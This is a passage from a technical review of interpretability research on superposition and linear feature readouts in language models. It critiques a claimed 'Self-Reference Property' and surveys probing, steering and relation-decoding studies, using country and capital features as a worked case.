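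R² is a demanding criterion for rare features. Shi and colleagues derive a limit which implies that, for m uncorrelated features of equal variance in d dimensions, linear decoders can't have an average R² above d/m. With 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, the average is at most 0.1. Suppose each feature is active in one text in a thousand, so that about 41 are active at a time, and the features' directions are random. The interference in a readout then has a standard deviation of about 0.1, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.01. That is ten times a rare feature's variance of 0.001, so by R² the raw readout is worse than a constant guess. But a threshold at 0.5 is five standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so in a text with 41 active features it would misclassify a given feature less than once in a million times.

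These features would fail a strict R² test but pass the working definition, which only requires the readout to be closer to the right value than to the wrong one in nearly every context. The working definition seems more useful for a yes-or-no feature such as "about France", because later parts of the network can apply a threshold to the readout. R² is better suited to features whose exact strength matters.

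### Features that occur together

The calculations so far treat interference as noise, but in real text related features tend to be active together. Prieto and colleagues studied this by training a small network on Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of text. The network compressed this input into fewer dimensions with a linear map, then reconstructed it with another linear map followed by a ReLU.

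In this network, related words had overlapping directions, and the overlap often helped. "December" raised the readout for "Christmas", and this was usually correct because the two words tend to occur together. When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out. The words associated with the Beatles are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. The network's R² for each of these words was close to zero when only that word was active, but above 0.5 in real text. In 81 percent of the test chunks that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The ReLU and a negative offset suppressed many of the false alarms caused by similar text that did not contain the word.

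The limit of d exact readouts may not apply to correlated features. If their values always fill at most d dimensions, a linear decoder can recover all of them perfectly. For example, when exactly one of three colours is always present, their values lie in a plane. Features in real text only approximate this condition. For the months, Prieto and colleagues obtained a linear R² of 0.98, although no two months had perpendicular directions. In a network with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5, they classed the 522 most frequent words as linearly superposed and 4,073 others as non-linearly superposed. Whether features are linearly decodable can therefore differ between common and rare features within one layer.

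They also explain why training might favour helpful overlap. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires feature vectors with a length of about one, so the total squared size of the weights grows with the number of features. If the model uses the correlations between features instead, that total only needs to equal the number of dimensions. A penalty on large weights therefore favours using the correlations, and so does having very few dimensions. In the experiments, both conditions led to clusters of related words and a circle of months, much like those researchers have found in language models.

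But a circle or cluster isn't by itself evidence of superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict whether one American city lies north-west of another, for example. The directions of the cities formed a map, although no pair of cities appeared together more than once. The network had learned two quantities, roughly latitude and longitude, which two dimensions can store without overlap.

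Helpful interference is another reason to test a France readout on texts such as "Paris, Texas". *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas in July", an unusual combination where the familiar correlations no longer help.

### How many features linear readouts can recover

Garg and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee. Suppose at most k of the m features are active, each with a value between −1 and 1, and fixed linear readouts must be within ε of each feature's value for every such input. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, the interference can't exceed k × ε/k = ε. The argument with random vectors shows that on the order of k² log m / ε² dimensions are enough. They also prove a lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), for fixed ε and m large enough compared with k. The number of dimensions needed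 therefore grows nearly quadratically with k for any choice of directions and readouts. Adding a threshold or a ReLU doesn't improve the scaling for features that are either on or off, because these functions never reverse the order of two readouts.

Non-linear decoders need far fewer dimensions. If the feature directions are suitable, they can recover every such input exactly from on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder searches for the feature values with the smallest total absolute value that fit the hidden state.

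Requiring success on every input is severe, since it includes the one combination of features whose interference all happens to point the same way. Vompa instead fixes one set of k active features and draws the directions at random. By this argument, and without other noise, all m readouts are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The number of dimensions needed now grows in proportion to k. For m = 100,000, d = 4,096, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula allows 30 active features, while the worst-case construction guarantees only 4 with the same dimensions and tolerance. Both figures are lower bounds, so the true limits may be higher. Vompa's guarantee also allows failures in any particular model, whose directions are fixed. A typical random set of directions works for most combinations of features but can still fail for some.

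Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for features that are either on or off and readouts followed by a threshold.

| Inputs covered | Decoder | Directions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every set of k features | Linear, within ε | Chosen to suit the task | d of order k² log m / ε² is enough (Garg and colleagues) |
| One set of k features, fixed in advance | Linear, within ε | Random | d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) is enough (Vompa) |
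| Every set of k features | Linear, then a threshold | All pairs overlap equally in size | k up to order √d (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) |
| Features active independently, k on average | Linear, then a threshold | Evenly spread, with small overlaps | k up to order d/log m (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) |
| Every set of k features | Search for the smallest total | Random directions are suitable | d of order k log(m/k) is enough for exact recovery (classical) |

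One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. Their theorem implies that thresholds can identify every set of up to 3 active features, but not every set of 4. Yet a threshold of 6/7 correctly picks out 6 active features in the case they plot.

None of these input models closely matches language. Features in real text are neither independent nor arranged to cause as much interference as possible, and nobody has a complete list of them from which to count k. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) notes that the readouts a model uses may also be worse than the best possible ones. But Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative non-linear decoding, so a model could store features too densely for any linear readout in one layer and still recover them over several layers. If so, failing to find a feature with a linear probe would be only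 weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's readout direction and the other features' directions, so the angles between feature directions alone don't determine it. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel, by adding the same large vector to each. The readout directions are nearly perpendicular to this vector, so it hardly affects the readouts. The construction requires long vectors. If all the vectors must have length about one, features do need nearly perpendicular directions.

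### Whether tokens have to share features

Saurez and colleagues use the shortage of dimensions to argue that transformers must build their vocabulary from shared features. A typical model has about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions. They conclude that the optimal unembedding vector w_t for a token t has the form

w_t = the sum of α_{t,f} d_f over the features f of token t,

with far fewer feature directions d_f than tokens. "Paris" might combine a direction for France with one for cities, and "Berlin" might combine the same city direction with one for Germany.

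The architecture makes the scores linear. The argument also assumes two things about language: that each text involves few features, and that many tokens share attributes. Both assumptions are plausible, but the second already contains much of the conclusion.

At most 4,000 of the 50,000 token vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so some must overlap. But overlapping is a weaker requirement than sharing directions, so the argument's conclusion that they must share directions doesn't follow. By the bound for random vectors, 50,000 directions fit into 4,000 dimensions with every overlap below 0.105, and random directions have no common parts that stand for France or cities. If only the top-scoring token matters, even two dimensions are enough in exact arithmetic, because the 50,000 vectors can be placed around a circle and a hidden state that points at one of them gives that token the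 highest score. Matching whole probability distributions takes more dimensions, but having fewer dimensions than tokens still doesn't mean the vectors must be made up of meaningful features.

Saurez and colleagues assume a penalty when two tokens share a direction, proportional to how often both are relevant in the same context. They don't derive this penalty from the training loss. They then compare giving every token its own perpendicular direction with using shared features, and they favor shared features because there are too few dimensions for the first design. The comparison leaves out a third design, in which every token has its own slightly overlapping direction, so it can't show that shared features are optimal.

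Any 50,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions can be written as weighted sums of 4,000 basis vectors, whatever the tokens mean. The formula is therefore a claim about meaning only if each token uses a few directions and those directions correspond to the token's attributes. Both conditions are assumptions of the argument.

Finally, they conclude that each d_f is a linearly decodable feature with a fixed direction. The direction is fixed because the unembedding is the same in every context. But the definition also requires the readout d_f · h(c) to be the same in every context with the same feature value. A token's score constrains only the weighted sum of its features' readouts. If "Paris" has weights of 1 on France and on cities, a score of 2 could come from readouts of 1 and 1 or of 2 and 0. The scores of other tokens add constraints, but the proof doesn't show that they determine each readout.

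The vocabulary may well have shared structure. The parallel differences that Park and colleagues measured, such as "queen" minus "king", are direct evidence for it, but Jiang and colleagues attribute them to training rather than to a shortage of dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a rival account, in which Liu and colleagues (2025) treat tokens themselves as the basic features. If the tokens' directions spread out evenly in d dimensions, their average squared overlap is 1/d, and the model's loss from interference should fall in proportion to 1/d. Liu and colleagues compared open language models and estimated an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues caution that the match doesn't identify the mechanism, but it does show that crowding in the vocabulary is compatible with an account with no shared semantic directions.

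### The "Apple" test

Words with two meanings seem to offer a direct test, because one token has to represent both meanings. Saurez and colleagues used "Apple", which can be a fruit or a company. They combined descriptions of four fruits (apple, grape, orange and banana) with descriptions of four companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon). The descriptions, such as "The fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity", don't name their subject. A classifier compared the model's internal vectors for each description with its vectors for the class names.

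Accuracy was 69 percent when a single "Apple" vector stood for both the fruit and the company, and 65.7 percent when "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple" were separate classes. Saurez and colleagues take the similar results as confirmation that both meanings coexist in superposition and that context changes their strength.

With a single "Apple" class, however, the classifier never has to distinguish the two meanings, since "Apple" is the right answer for both. Separate classes do require the distinction, but overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the classifier made it. If the eight classes are equally large, descriptions of the two Apples make up a quarter of the data, so a classifier that confused the fruit with the company every time could still score 75 percent by getting everything else right. Counting how often the classifier confuses the two Apple classes would be more informative.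 Saurez and colleagues do show plots in which the descriptions cluster around their classes, which is some evidence that the model separates the meanings in context.

Eight classes fit easily into a space with dozens or thousands of dimensions, so separating them doesn't require superposition. Prieto and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions. The fruit and company directions could be exactly perpendicular, in which case they would not be in superposition with each other even if the vector for "Apple" contained both.

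A better test of whether "Apple" carries both meanings would fit a fruit readout and a company readout on other words, such as "grape" and "Google", and apply both to "Apple" on its own. High values on both would support the claim that the token carries both at once, especially if "grape" scored high only on the fruit readout and "Google" only on the company readout. A test for superposition would also need to measure how much the two directions overlap, and whether each readout still works when the other feature is active, as in a text about a technology company that buys an orchard.

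## Using a word's own vector to find a feature

Finding a readout direction usually means labelling many texts. Saurez and colleagues propose instead running the word "France" through the model on its own and using its hidden state as the direction of the France feature. They justify this with a theorem, the Self-Reference Property. By this theorem, if a token t has a feature that passes through a linear map such as the unembedding, then the token's hidden state h_t is proportional to the feature's direction d. A description that never names France, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", should then have a large component along the hidden state of "France".

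### From the word to the direction

Saurez and colleagues argue as follows:

1. By the invariant-subspace theorem, one subspace contains the France information in every context.
2. This subspace is a line, made up of the multiples of d.
3. "France" is the standard expression of the feature, so h_t = λd + η, where λ is not zero and η is at right angles to d.
4. "France" mainly expresses this one feature, so η is small and h_t is roughly proportional to d.

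Step 1 relies on the theorem, whose proof has a gap, and the split in step 3 is possible for almost any vector and any direction. The conclusion therefore depends on step 4, an assumption about words that doesn't follow from the architecture.

Even a fairly small η can make the method fail. In the worked example, the readout direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), and "France" has the state (2, 1), which is only 27 degrees from w. The part of it at right angles to w is (0.8, −0.6). The state for "the country of the Eiffel Tower", (−2, 4), contains −4 times that part, and the state at "Seoul" in the flight sentence, (5, −5), contains 7 times that part. The dot product with the "France" state is therefore 0 for the Eiffel Tower and 5 for Seoul, so Seoul scores as more French than the Eiffel Tower when the word's own vector is used. These states meet both conditions of the definition, so the definition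 doesn't imply the Self-Reference Property.

Words have many properties besides their main meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, give the example of "boat", which is also a lowercase English noun that starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". When they multiplied hidden states in Llama 2 7B by the OV maps of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings, accuracy on word analogies rose from 47 to 80 percent. This suggests that much of the original hidden state encoded information other than meaning.

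A word on its own can also be ambiguous. Feucht and colleagues found that their method did much worse on currencies without an introductory phrase such as "You will have to pay in", possibly because a word like "real" isn't recognisable as a currency out of context. Country names such as "Georgia" and "Turkey" could cause the same problem.

A concept can also be broader than its name. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that a hidden state usually carries more information about a concept than its name token expresses. For example, the hidden state for a picture of a bicycle on a blank background may also carry information about riders, roads and handles. The study therefore describes each concept by a set of vocabulary directions instead of one.

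### Subtracting what the class words share

Country names have "is a country" in common, which is no help in telling them apart. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, for "is a country", "France" and "South Korea", and that the word "France" has the state (3, 1, 0) and "South Korea" has (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.9. Their mean is (3, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. Saurez and colleagues do the same for K class words and scale each result to length one:

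d_k = (h_k − h̄) / |h_k − h̄|

Here h_k is the vector for class word k and h̄ is the mean of all K vectors.

The resulting direction depends on the list of classes. If m of the K words share a property equally strongly, each of them keeps a fraction 1 − m/K of it. All K words share "is a country", so the subtraction removes it completely. In a list of France, Germany, Spain, Italy and South Korea, "France" keeps a fifth of "is in Europe", but if the other four countries were in Asia, it would keep four fifths. The subtraction also leaves anything that differs between the words, including their spelling and number of tokens.

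Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a similar method on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the hidden state just before the model's answer, and subtracted the mean for other randomly chosen words. Adding the resulting vector strongly enough influenced the model's responses. Because the other words were unrelated, such a vector for "France" would probably keep most of the component for "is a country". That is fine for making a model talk about France, but it makes the vector less suitable for telling France from South Korea.

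### Three classifiers built from class words

Saurez and colleagues tested three procedures that differ only in a transformation, φ:

1. Run each class word through the model and record the output of one attention head.
2. Apply φ to each of these vectors and scale the results to length one.
3. Run a description through the model, record the same head's output and apply φ.
4. Take the dot product of the result with each class vector, and choose the class with the highest one.

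In the zero-shot procedure, φ subtracts the mean of the class words, so nothing is trained. But descriptions may differ from single words in some general way that adds the same vector b to every description. Each description's score for class k would then change by b · d_k, which could favour the same class every time. Subtracting the descriptions' own mean instead would correct this without using any labels.

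The second procedure multiplies each vector by a matrix W, trained on the class words alone to minimise

L = −Σ_k log [ exp(W h_k · c_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(W h_k · c_j / τ) ].

Here c_k is the prototype for class k, a vector from the same head, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between classes. The loss is low when each W h_k has a much larger dot product with its own prototype than with the others. Saurez and colleagues call this an unsupervised probe because it uses no labelled descriptions, although it needs the list of classes.

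With five classes, W has only five training examples. In plain gradient descent, each update to W is a sum of terms of the form v h_kᵀ, for some vector v. These updates don't change how W maps the part of a description's vector that is orthogonal to all the class words' vectors, and the loss does not constrain that mapping.

In the third procedure, φ is the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. This encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Saurez and colleagues trained one autoencoder per head on descriptions alone, without class words. A class word and a description match if they strongly activate the same entries.

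### Accuracy on eight tasks

They ran the procedures on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 Small. The eight tasks covered animals, countries, cartoon characters' phrases, quotations from authors, languages, emotional sentences, fruits and companies. They scored each attention head separately. An OV map turns a feature's direction into another fixed direction, so the comparison should still work on a head's output unless the map removes the feature. Some heads may be much better suited to the comparison than others, since *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies particular heads that carry the meanings of words and longer names between positions.

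The table gives the best head's accuracy, in percent, on six of the tasks. "Asking the model" means adding up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of each class name after the prompt, then choosing the class with the highest total.

| Model and method | Animals | Countries | Authors | Languages | Emotions | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing, equal classes | 16.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
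| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 84.2 | 83.0 | 63.0 | 89.1 | 52.4 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained map | 94.3 | 79.6 | 75.1 | 87.8 | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SAE | 92.1 | 75.6 | 70.3 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, asking the model | 99.7 | 79.5 | 68.8 | 94.0 | 68.4 | 88.5 |
| GPT-2 Small, zero-shot | 25.4 | 37.6 | 20.1 | 88.1 | 17.4 | 29.1 |
| GPT-2 Small, trained map | 26.3 | 56.7 | 21.8 | 83.4 | 21.3 | 63.3 |
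| GPT-2 Small, SAE | 26.7 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 84.0 | 17.7 | 52.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, asking the model | 35.3 | 25.6 | 12.5 | 15.7 | 49.8 | 29.5 |

The three larger models did far better than chance on most tasks. The trained map beat the zero-shot procedure in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and task, though not on Countries in either Llama model. GPT-2 Small did well only on languages, where script is a strong clue because Russian, Hindi and Chinese each use a different one. Its weak scores elsewhere are hard to reconcile with a property that is supposed to follow from the architecture, which GPT-2 shares. A possible explanation is that the small model doesn't infer from a description which author or emotion it concerns.

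Asking the model beat all three procedures in 14 of the 32 combinations, including animals and emotions in every model. In other cases the head did much better. On Countries, for example, Mistral reached 88.6 percent with the trained map and 33.9 percent when asked. This could mean that a head carries information that doesn't appear in the model's answers, but the scoring may also explain the gap. Adding up log-probabilities penalises names with more tokens, so a class called "South America" would be at a disadvantage against "Asia".

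### What the scores measure

The classes in the Countries task may have been continents. The main text uses France and South Korea as its examples, but the appendix describes the dataset as all the countries in the world, grouped by continent. This fits the numbers, since five classes of 39 make 195, the usual count of countries. If so, the 83 percent is evidence that "Europe" picks out European countries, and the task doesn't test whether "France" picks out descriptions of France. The baseline would also be higher, because 54 of the 195 countries are in Africa and always answering "Africa" would be right 28 percent of the time.

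Other details of the datasets are uncertain. For the authors task, the main text lists 50 quotations from each of six authors (300 in total), while the appendix lists 20 from each of seven (140 in total). If Llama 3 8B's score of 68.75 percent when asked is simply the share of correct answers, it isn't possible with either total.

Choosing the best head also raises the scores. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads. Suppose that in each head the descriptions form five tight clusters, one per class, and that each cluster is closest to a random class word. The chance that at least four of the five clusters match the right word is 21/3,125, so we would expect about seven heads to score 80 percent or more by luck. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. If their answers were random on 300 items with six classes, we would expect the best head to score about 22 percent, and GPT-2's results on authors and emotions are no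 better than that. Choosing the head on one half of the descriptions and scoring it on the other would fix this problem.

A comparison across all heads avoids this problem. For each head in Llama 3 8B, Saurez and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a class word and the average description of its own class, and compared it with the average similarity to other classes. The word was closer to its own class in 86 percent of heads for cartoon characters, 89.6 percent for emotions, 91.5 percent for countries and 97.6 percent for animals. Random matching would give about half, so this is better evidence that words and descriptions have something in common than the accuracy table is.

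The test still requires much less than the theorem, which predicts that the word's vector is nearly proportional to the feature's direction. A head passes even if the similarity is only 0.12 for the word's own class and averages 0.10 for the others. It can also pass when a wrong class has the highest similarity. If a word has a similarity of 0.5 to its own class, 0.6 to one other class and 0.1 to three more, the average for the other four is 0.225, which is still below 0.5.

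The table has no supervised probes, so we can't tell whether 83 percent is close to the best a linear readout of the same head could do. A difference of class averages or a probe with a penalty on large weights, fitted on half the descriptions and tested on the rest, would have given a fair comparison.

For the sparse autoencoders, they also compared the 32 entries most active for a class word with the 32 most often active for descriptions of that class. The two sets shared 15 entries for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. The overlap expected by chance, 0.25 entries on average for two random sets of 32 from a dictionary of 4,096, is too low a baseline because some entries may be active for almost any animal. A better baseline is the overlap between "reptile" and descriptions of fish, which Saurez and colleagues don't report. If those also shared 20 or more entries, the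 overlap within each class would mostly reflect what animals have in common. The training data may also have been small. All eight tasks together have only 2,155 descriptions, so if the autoencoders were trained on nothing else, they may have learned little beyond these classes.

They also trained the map W on the words for the odd-numbered months, then applied it to all twelve. In two-dimensional plots, the even-numbered months formed clusters around their own words. They present this as evidence that the map generalises to new classes, but report no accuracy for this test. The procedure still used the words for the held-out months as reference points, and the months might have formed clusters without any training. Comparing the map's accuracy on the held-out months with the zero-shot accuracy would show whether training helped.

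### Directions from labelled texts

If labelled texts are available, the simplest alternative is the difference between the class averages, usually called the difference of means. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) benchmarked methods for detecting concepts in passages. The difference of means tied for first with a supervised probe and with ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did significantly worse than five supervised methods.

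Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, that a classifier trained on all of an autoencoder's entries often beat a probe on hidden states at detecting toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. This doesn't contradict the *AxBench* result, because a classifier that is trained on labels and can combine thousands of entries is much stronger than a single entry. The comparison was also uneven, since the autoencoder features covered every token of a text while the probe used only the last one. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the *AxBench* ranking for steering.

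Which tokens a method reads matters, but less than how it calculates the direction. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 17 concepts and three models, the best way of combining tokens reached 0.780 and the last token alone reached 0.764. The gap was 0.04 to 0.11 on harder concepts that were still detectable. Switching from the difference of means to RepE, another way to construct the direction, changed the score by 0.15. Agarwal also found that directions which detected a concept well often had little effect when used for steering.

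Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of words against contexts in *MAxBench*, which covers six concepts that each have many values, including countries and days of the week. For countries, they used sentences such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is" and recorded the hidden state just before the answer. They then moved the model's states towards points in each method's representation of the concept, and scored the output from 0 to 2 on whether it was fluent, on topic and varied. In Gemma 3 1B, the five methods that combined a mean with several directions from these contexts scored between 1.54 and 1.59, while vectors from the embedding table scored 1.15. Embedding vectors haven't been through any layers, so the hidden state of a word run through the model might do better.

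Much of the advantage came from the mean. Random points scattered around it scored 1.39 in the same model, but did much worse in the others. This mean is close to what the zero-shot procedure removes. The part that all countries share has to be removed to tell France from South Korea, but it is needed to make a model write about countries in general. On larger models, prompting for the concept generally worked best.

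How closely a concept's name matches the texts about it seems to depend on the concept. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors from generated texts about mathematical concepts and emotions, then compared each vector with the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the mean cosine similarity was 0.09 for emotions, while the median for mathematical concepts was 0.01, about what unrelated directions would give. Among single-token names, an emotion's vector matched its own name best out of 12 in 78 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for mathematical concepts. These results don't refute the Self-Reference Property, which concerns the hidden state of a name rather than the direction that makes the model write it, but they suggest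 that success with emotions or countries may not carry over to more abstract concepts.

Gangloff also ran a control that the class-word experiments lack, using only statistics of the words in each text. It separated texts about one concept from all others with a score of 0.98, on the same scale as Agarwal's, while vectors from the models' hidden states scored only 0.72 to 0.79. "Eiffel Tower" and "France" occur together so often that a method based on word counts might link them without a transformer. Running such a method on Saurez and colleagues' descriptions would show how much of the accuracy requires the model's hidden states.

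The choice of texts can matter more than the method. Gangloff's vectors were mostly near chance at identifying whether an object belongs to a mathematical structure, such as whether the integers form an abelian group, with scores between 0.44 and 0.67. Gangloff then computed a difference of means from the hidden states at the object's name in questions such as "Is x a c? Answer yes or no.", where x is an object and c a structure. These vectors scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on objects left out of the calculation. For countries, one could take the hidden state at "Marseille" or "Eiffel Tower" in questions about which country each belongs to. Comparing the resulting direction with the hidden state of "France", on descriptions not used to compute either, would test the Self-Reference Property far more directly than the eight tasks did.

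## Countries and capitals as a worked case

"The France and Paris feature" can refer to the entity France, the category of countries, the attribute of being located in France, or the relation "capital of". These are different functions of the context, so a model can represent one linearly without representing the others that way.

| Feature | Value f(c) | Contexts that share a value | Readout that would recover it |
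| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | What the phrase ending here names | "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" (France) | At the phrase's last word: 1 for France, 0 for anything else |
| Category | Whether the phrase names a country | "France" and "Peru" (yes) | 1 for every country, 0 for cities and fruit |
| Attribute | Which country the named place is in | "Paris" and "Marseille" (France) | One number per country; the one for France is 1 for every place in France |
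| Relation | Which fact the text asks for | "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Peru is" (capital) | At the last word: 1 for questions about capitals, 0 for questions about currencies or languages |

The earlier feature "which country is this about" has the value France at both "France" and "Marseille", so it merges France as an entity with France as an attribute of a city. A model could store these two differently.

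"Capital of" is also ambiguous. In the table, it means a property of the context (the text calls for a capital), but it can also mean a map from countries to cities. A map doesn't assign values to contexts, so neither condition of the definition applies to it directly. Much of the research is about whether a single linear operation turns the hidden state for any country into the state for its capital.

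Since almost every country has exactly one capital, "which country is this" and "what is this country's capital" sort countries into the same groups. A readout that recovers "Paris" from the hidden state at "France" is therefore also a readout for France, with a different label. A readout for continents doesn't identify the country in this way, because many countries share a continent.

### Adding a vector to get the capital

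The oldest evidence comes from word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector. In these vectors, "Paris" minus "France" plus "Poland" is close to "Warsaw". This works if the difference between a capital and its country is roughly the same for every pair, so it is evidence about the map from countries to capitals. We can't use it to test whether different contexts share a feature, because a word has the same vector in every context.

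Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a similar addition inside GPT2-Medium. They gave the model an example about France, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They applied the unembedding to the hidden state after each layer to see which token scored highest. At layer 18, the top token was "Poland". The feedforward part of layer 19 then added a vector to the residual stream, and the top token became "Warsaw".

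They saved this kind of vector and used it in place of the feedforward output in layers 18 to 23 on nonsense text, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. The repetition leads the model to predict "China", but the text does not call for a capital. With the saved vector, the correct capital rose from about tenth place to about third on average and became the top token in 21.3 percent of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37 percent of cases.

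The saved vector came from a single prompt but worked for other countries in unrelated text, which is evidence that different contexts share the relation. However, the experiment tests only the effect of adding the vector, not whether it could be used as a readout to detect questions about capitals. The unembedding is a linear readout, apart from the final normalisation, but in the middle layers it recovered the country's name.

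Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for one-to-one relations. A constant offset can't represent "located in" exactly, because adding the same vector to "Paris" and to "Marseille" could give "France" both times only if the two cities had the same vector.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* that training can produce such an addition in a simplified transformer with one attention layer. Ignoring noise, they write a country as 0.1a + b and its capital as a + b, where a stands for the task, b for the particular country, and the two are at right angles. Attention recovers a from the rest of the prompt, and adding it to the country gives 1.1a + b, which points in almost the same direction as the capital. The model learns to do this when trained on question-and-answer sentences, but it memorises the individual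 b's when trained on bare word pairs. The artificial data have only two opposite values for each task, b and −b, and already contain the constant offset, so the proof explains how a model could learn to use this geometry but not why countries and capitals would have it.

### One map for many countries

Adding a vector moves every country's hidden state by the same amount. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more flexible operation, mostly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Let s be the hidden state at the country's name in an earlier layer, and let o be the last-layer state from which the model predicts the capital. The computation from s to o is non-linear, but they approximated it by

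o ≈ βWs + b.

The matrix W contains the derivatives of o with respect to s, averaged over eight countries. Each derivative measures how much one number in o changes when one number in s changes slightly. The term b is the average remainder. W alone underestimates how much o changes, so it is multiplied by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

Apart from the final normalisation, the score of a token y with unembedding row u_y is then

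u_y · (βWs + b) = (β u_y W) · s + u_y · b.

The map is a linear readout of s with an offset, so it gives a readout direction for every capital. Its top token matched the model's own answer for 84 to 87 percent of countries, depending on which of four wordings the question used. Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the map to calculate how s must change for the model to name a different capital. They inverted only the directions that W stretches most, because inverting the others would mean dividing by tiny factors, which would magnify noise. After s was changed this way, the model named the intended capital 92 to 94 percent of the time.

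These results are good evidence for a linear readout of the entity, and the model evidently uses what the readout finds. But the test covered only 24 countries, with eight used in each fit, and scored only the first token of each capital. The researchers also fitted a new map for each wording, so the similar scores don't show that one map works for all four. Maps fitted on prompts with worked examples did about as well on states from prompts containing only the subject, which is better evidence of sharing. However, the prompts always named the country, so it is still unknown whether the same map works at the end of "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

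A further experiment showed that the readout can differ from the model's output. The researchers gave GPT-J text that twice stated a falsehood, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then let the model complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model ranked the true answer first in 2 percent of cases. The map for the relevant relation, applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54 percent. The state at "England" often still encoded the right capital when the model was about to write "Oslo". Grouping contexts by the model's answer would therefore have put the England prompt with contexts about Norway.

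Many relations don't have such a linear map. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, and in 48 percent of them the map matched the model's predictions for most subjects. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method they tried matched in more than 6 percent of cases, even though GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. This fits the later finding that GPT-J represents relations linearly when the two related words often occur together.

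### A vector for the question

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the relation as a property of the context. Their prompts listed pairs, such as countries with their capitals, and ended with a country whose capital was missing. To find the attention heads that carry the task, they shuffled the answers so the pairs followed no rule. They then replaced one head's output with its average from correctly paired prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. In GPT-J, they chose the ten heads with the largest effect across many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

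With the vector for capitals added about a third of the way through the network, GPT-J gave the capital 83.2 percent of the time when prompted with only a country's name. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands" with tulips and windmills, but it wrote about Amsterdam when the vector was added.

A function vector doesn't work like an offset between word vectors. Adding it in late layers had much less effect than adding it earlier, which suggests that later non-linear steps find the capital. The vector also encodes more than high scores for the names of capitals. Applying the unembedding to it gives high scores to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but another vector that Todd and colleagues built to reproduce its scores across the entire vocabulary reached only 29.0 percent accuracy.

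They could also combine the vectors of different tasks. For lists of countries, they computed

last country's capital = first country's capital + copy the last country − copy the first country.

Adding the combined vector made GPT-J name the last country's capital 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the model was shown ten examples and 15 percent with a function vector taken directly from this task. The result suggests that the model can represent the choice of country separately from the choice of fact.

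Of the studies so far, this one gives the strongest evidence that contexts share a relation, since the same vector works for many countries and in several kinds of text. But the vector, like the saved feedforward vector, is added to a hidden state rather than used as a readout.

### Athens − Greece + China = Beijing

Feucht and colleagues brought the analogy test back to language models in November 2025. They distinguish concept heads, the ones that copy word meanings, from token heads, which copy the exact spelling. The OV map of a concept head should therefore keep what a hidden state contains about meaning and discard much of the rest. The researchers added up the OV maps of the 80 strongest concept heads in Llama 2 7B to get one matrix L:

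L = the sum of W_O W_V over the 80 heads.

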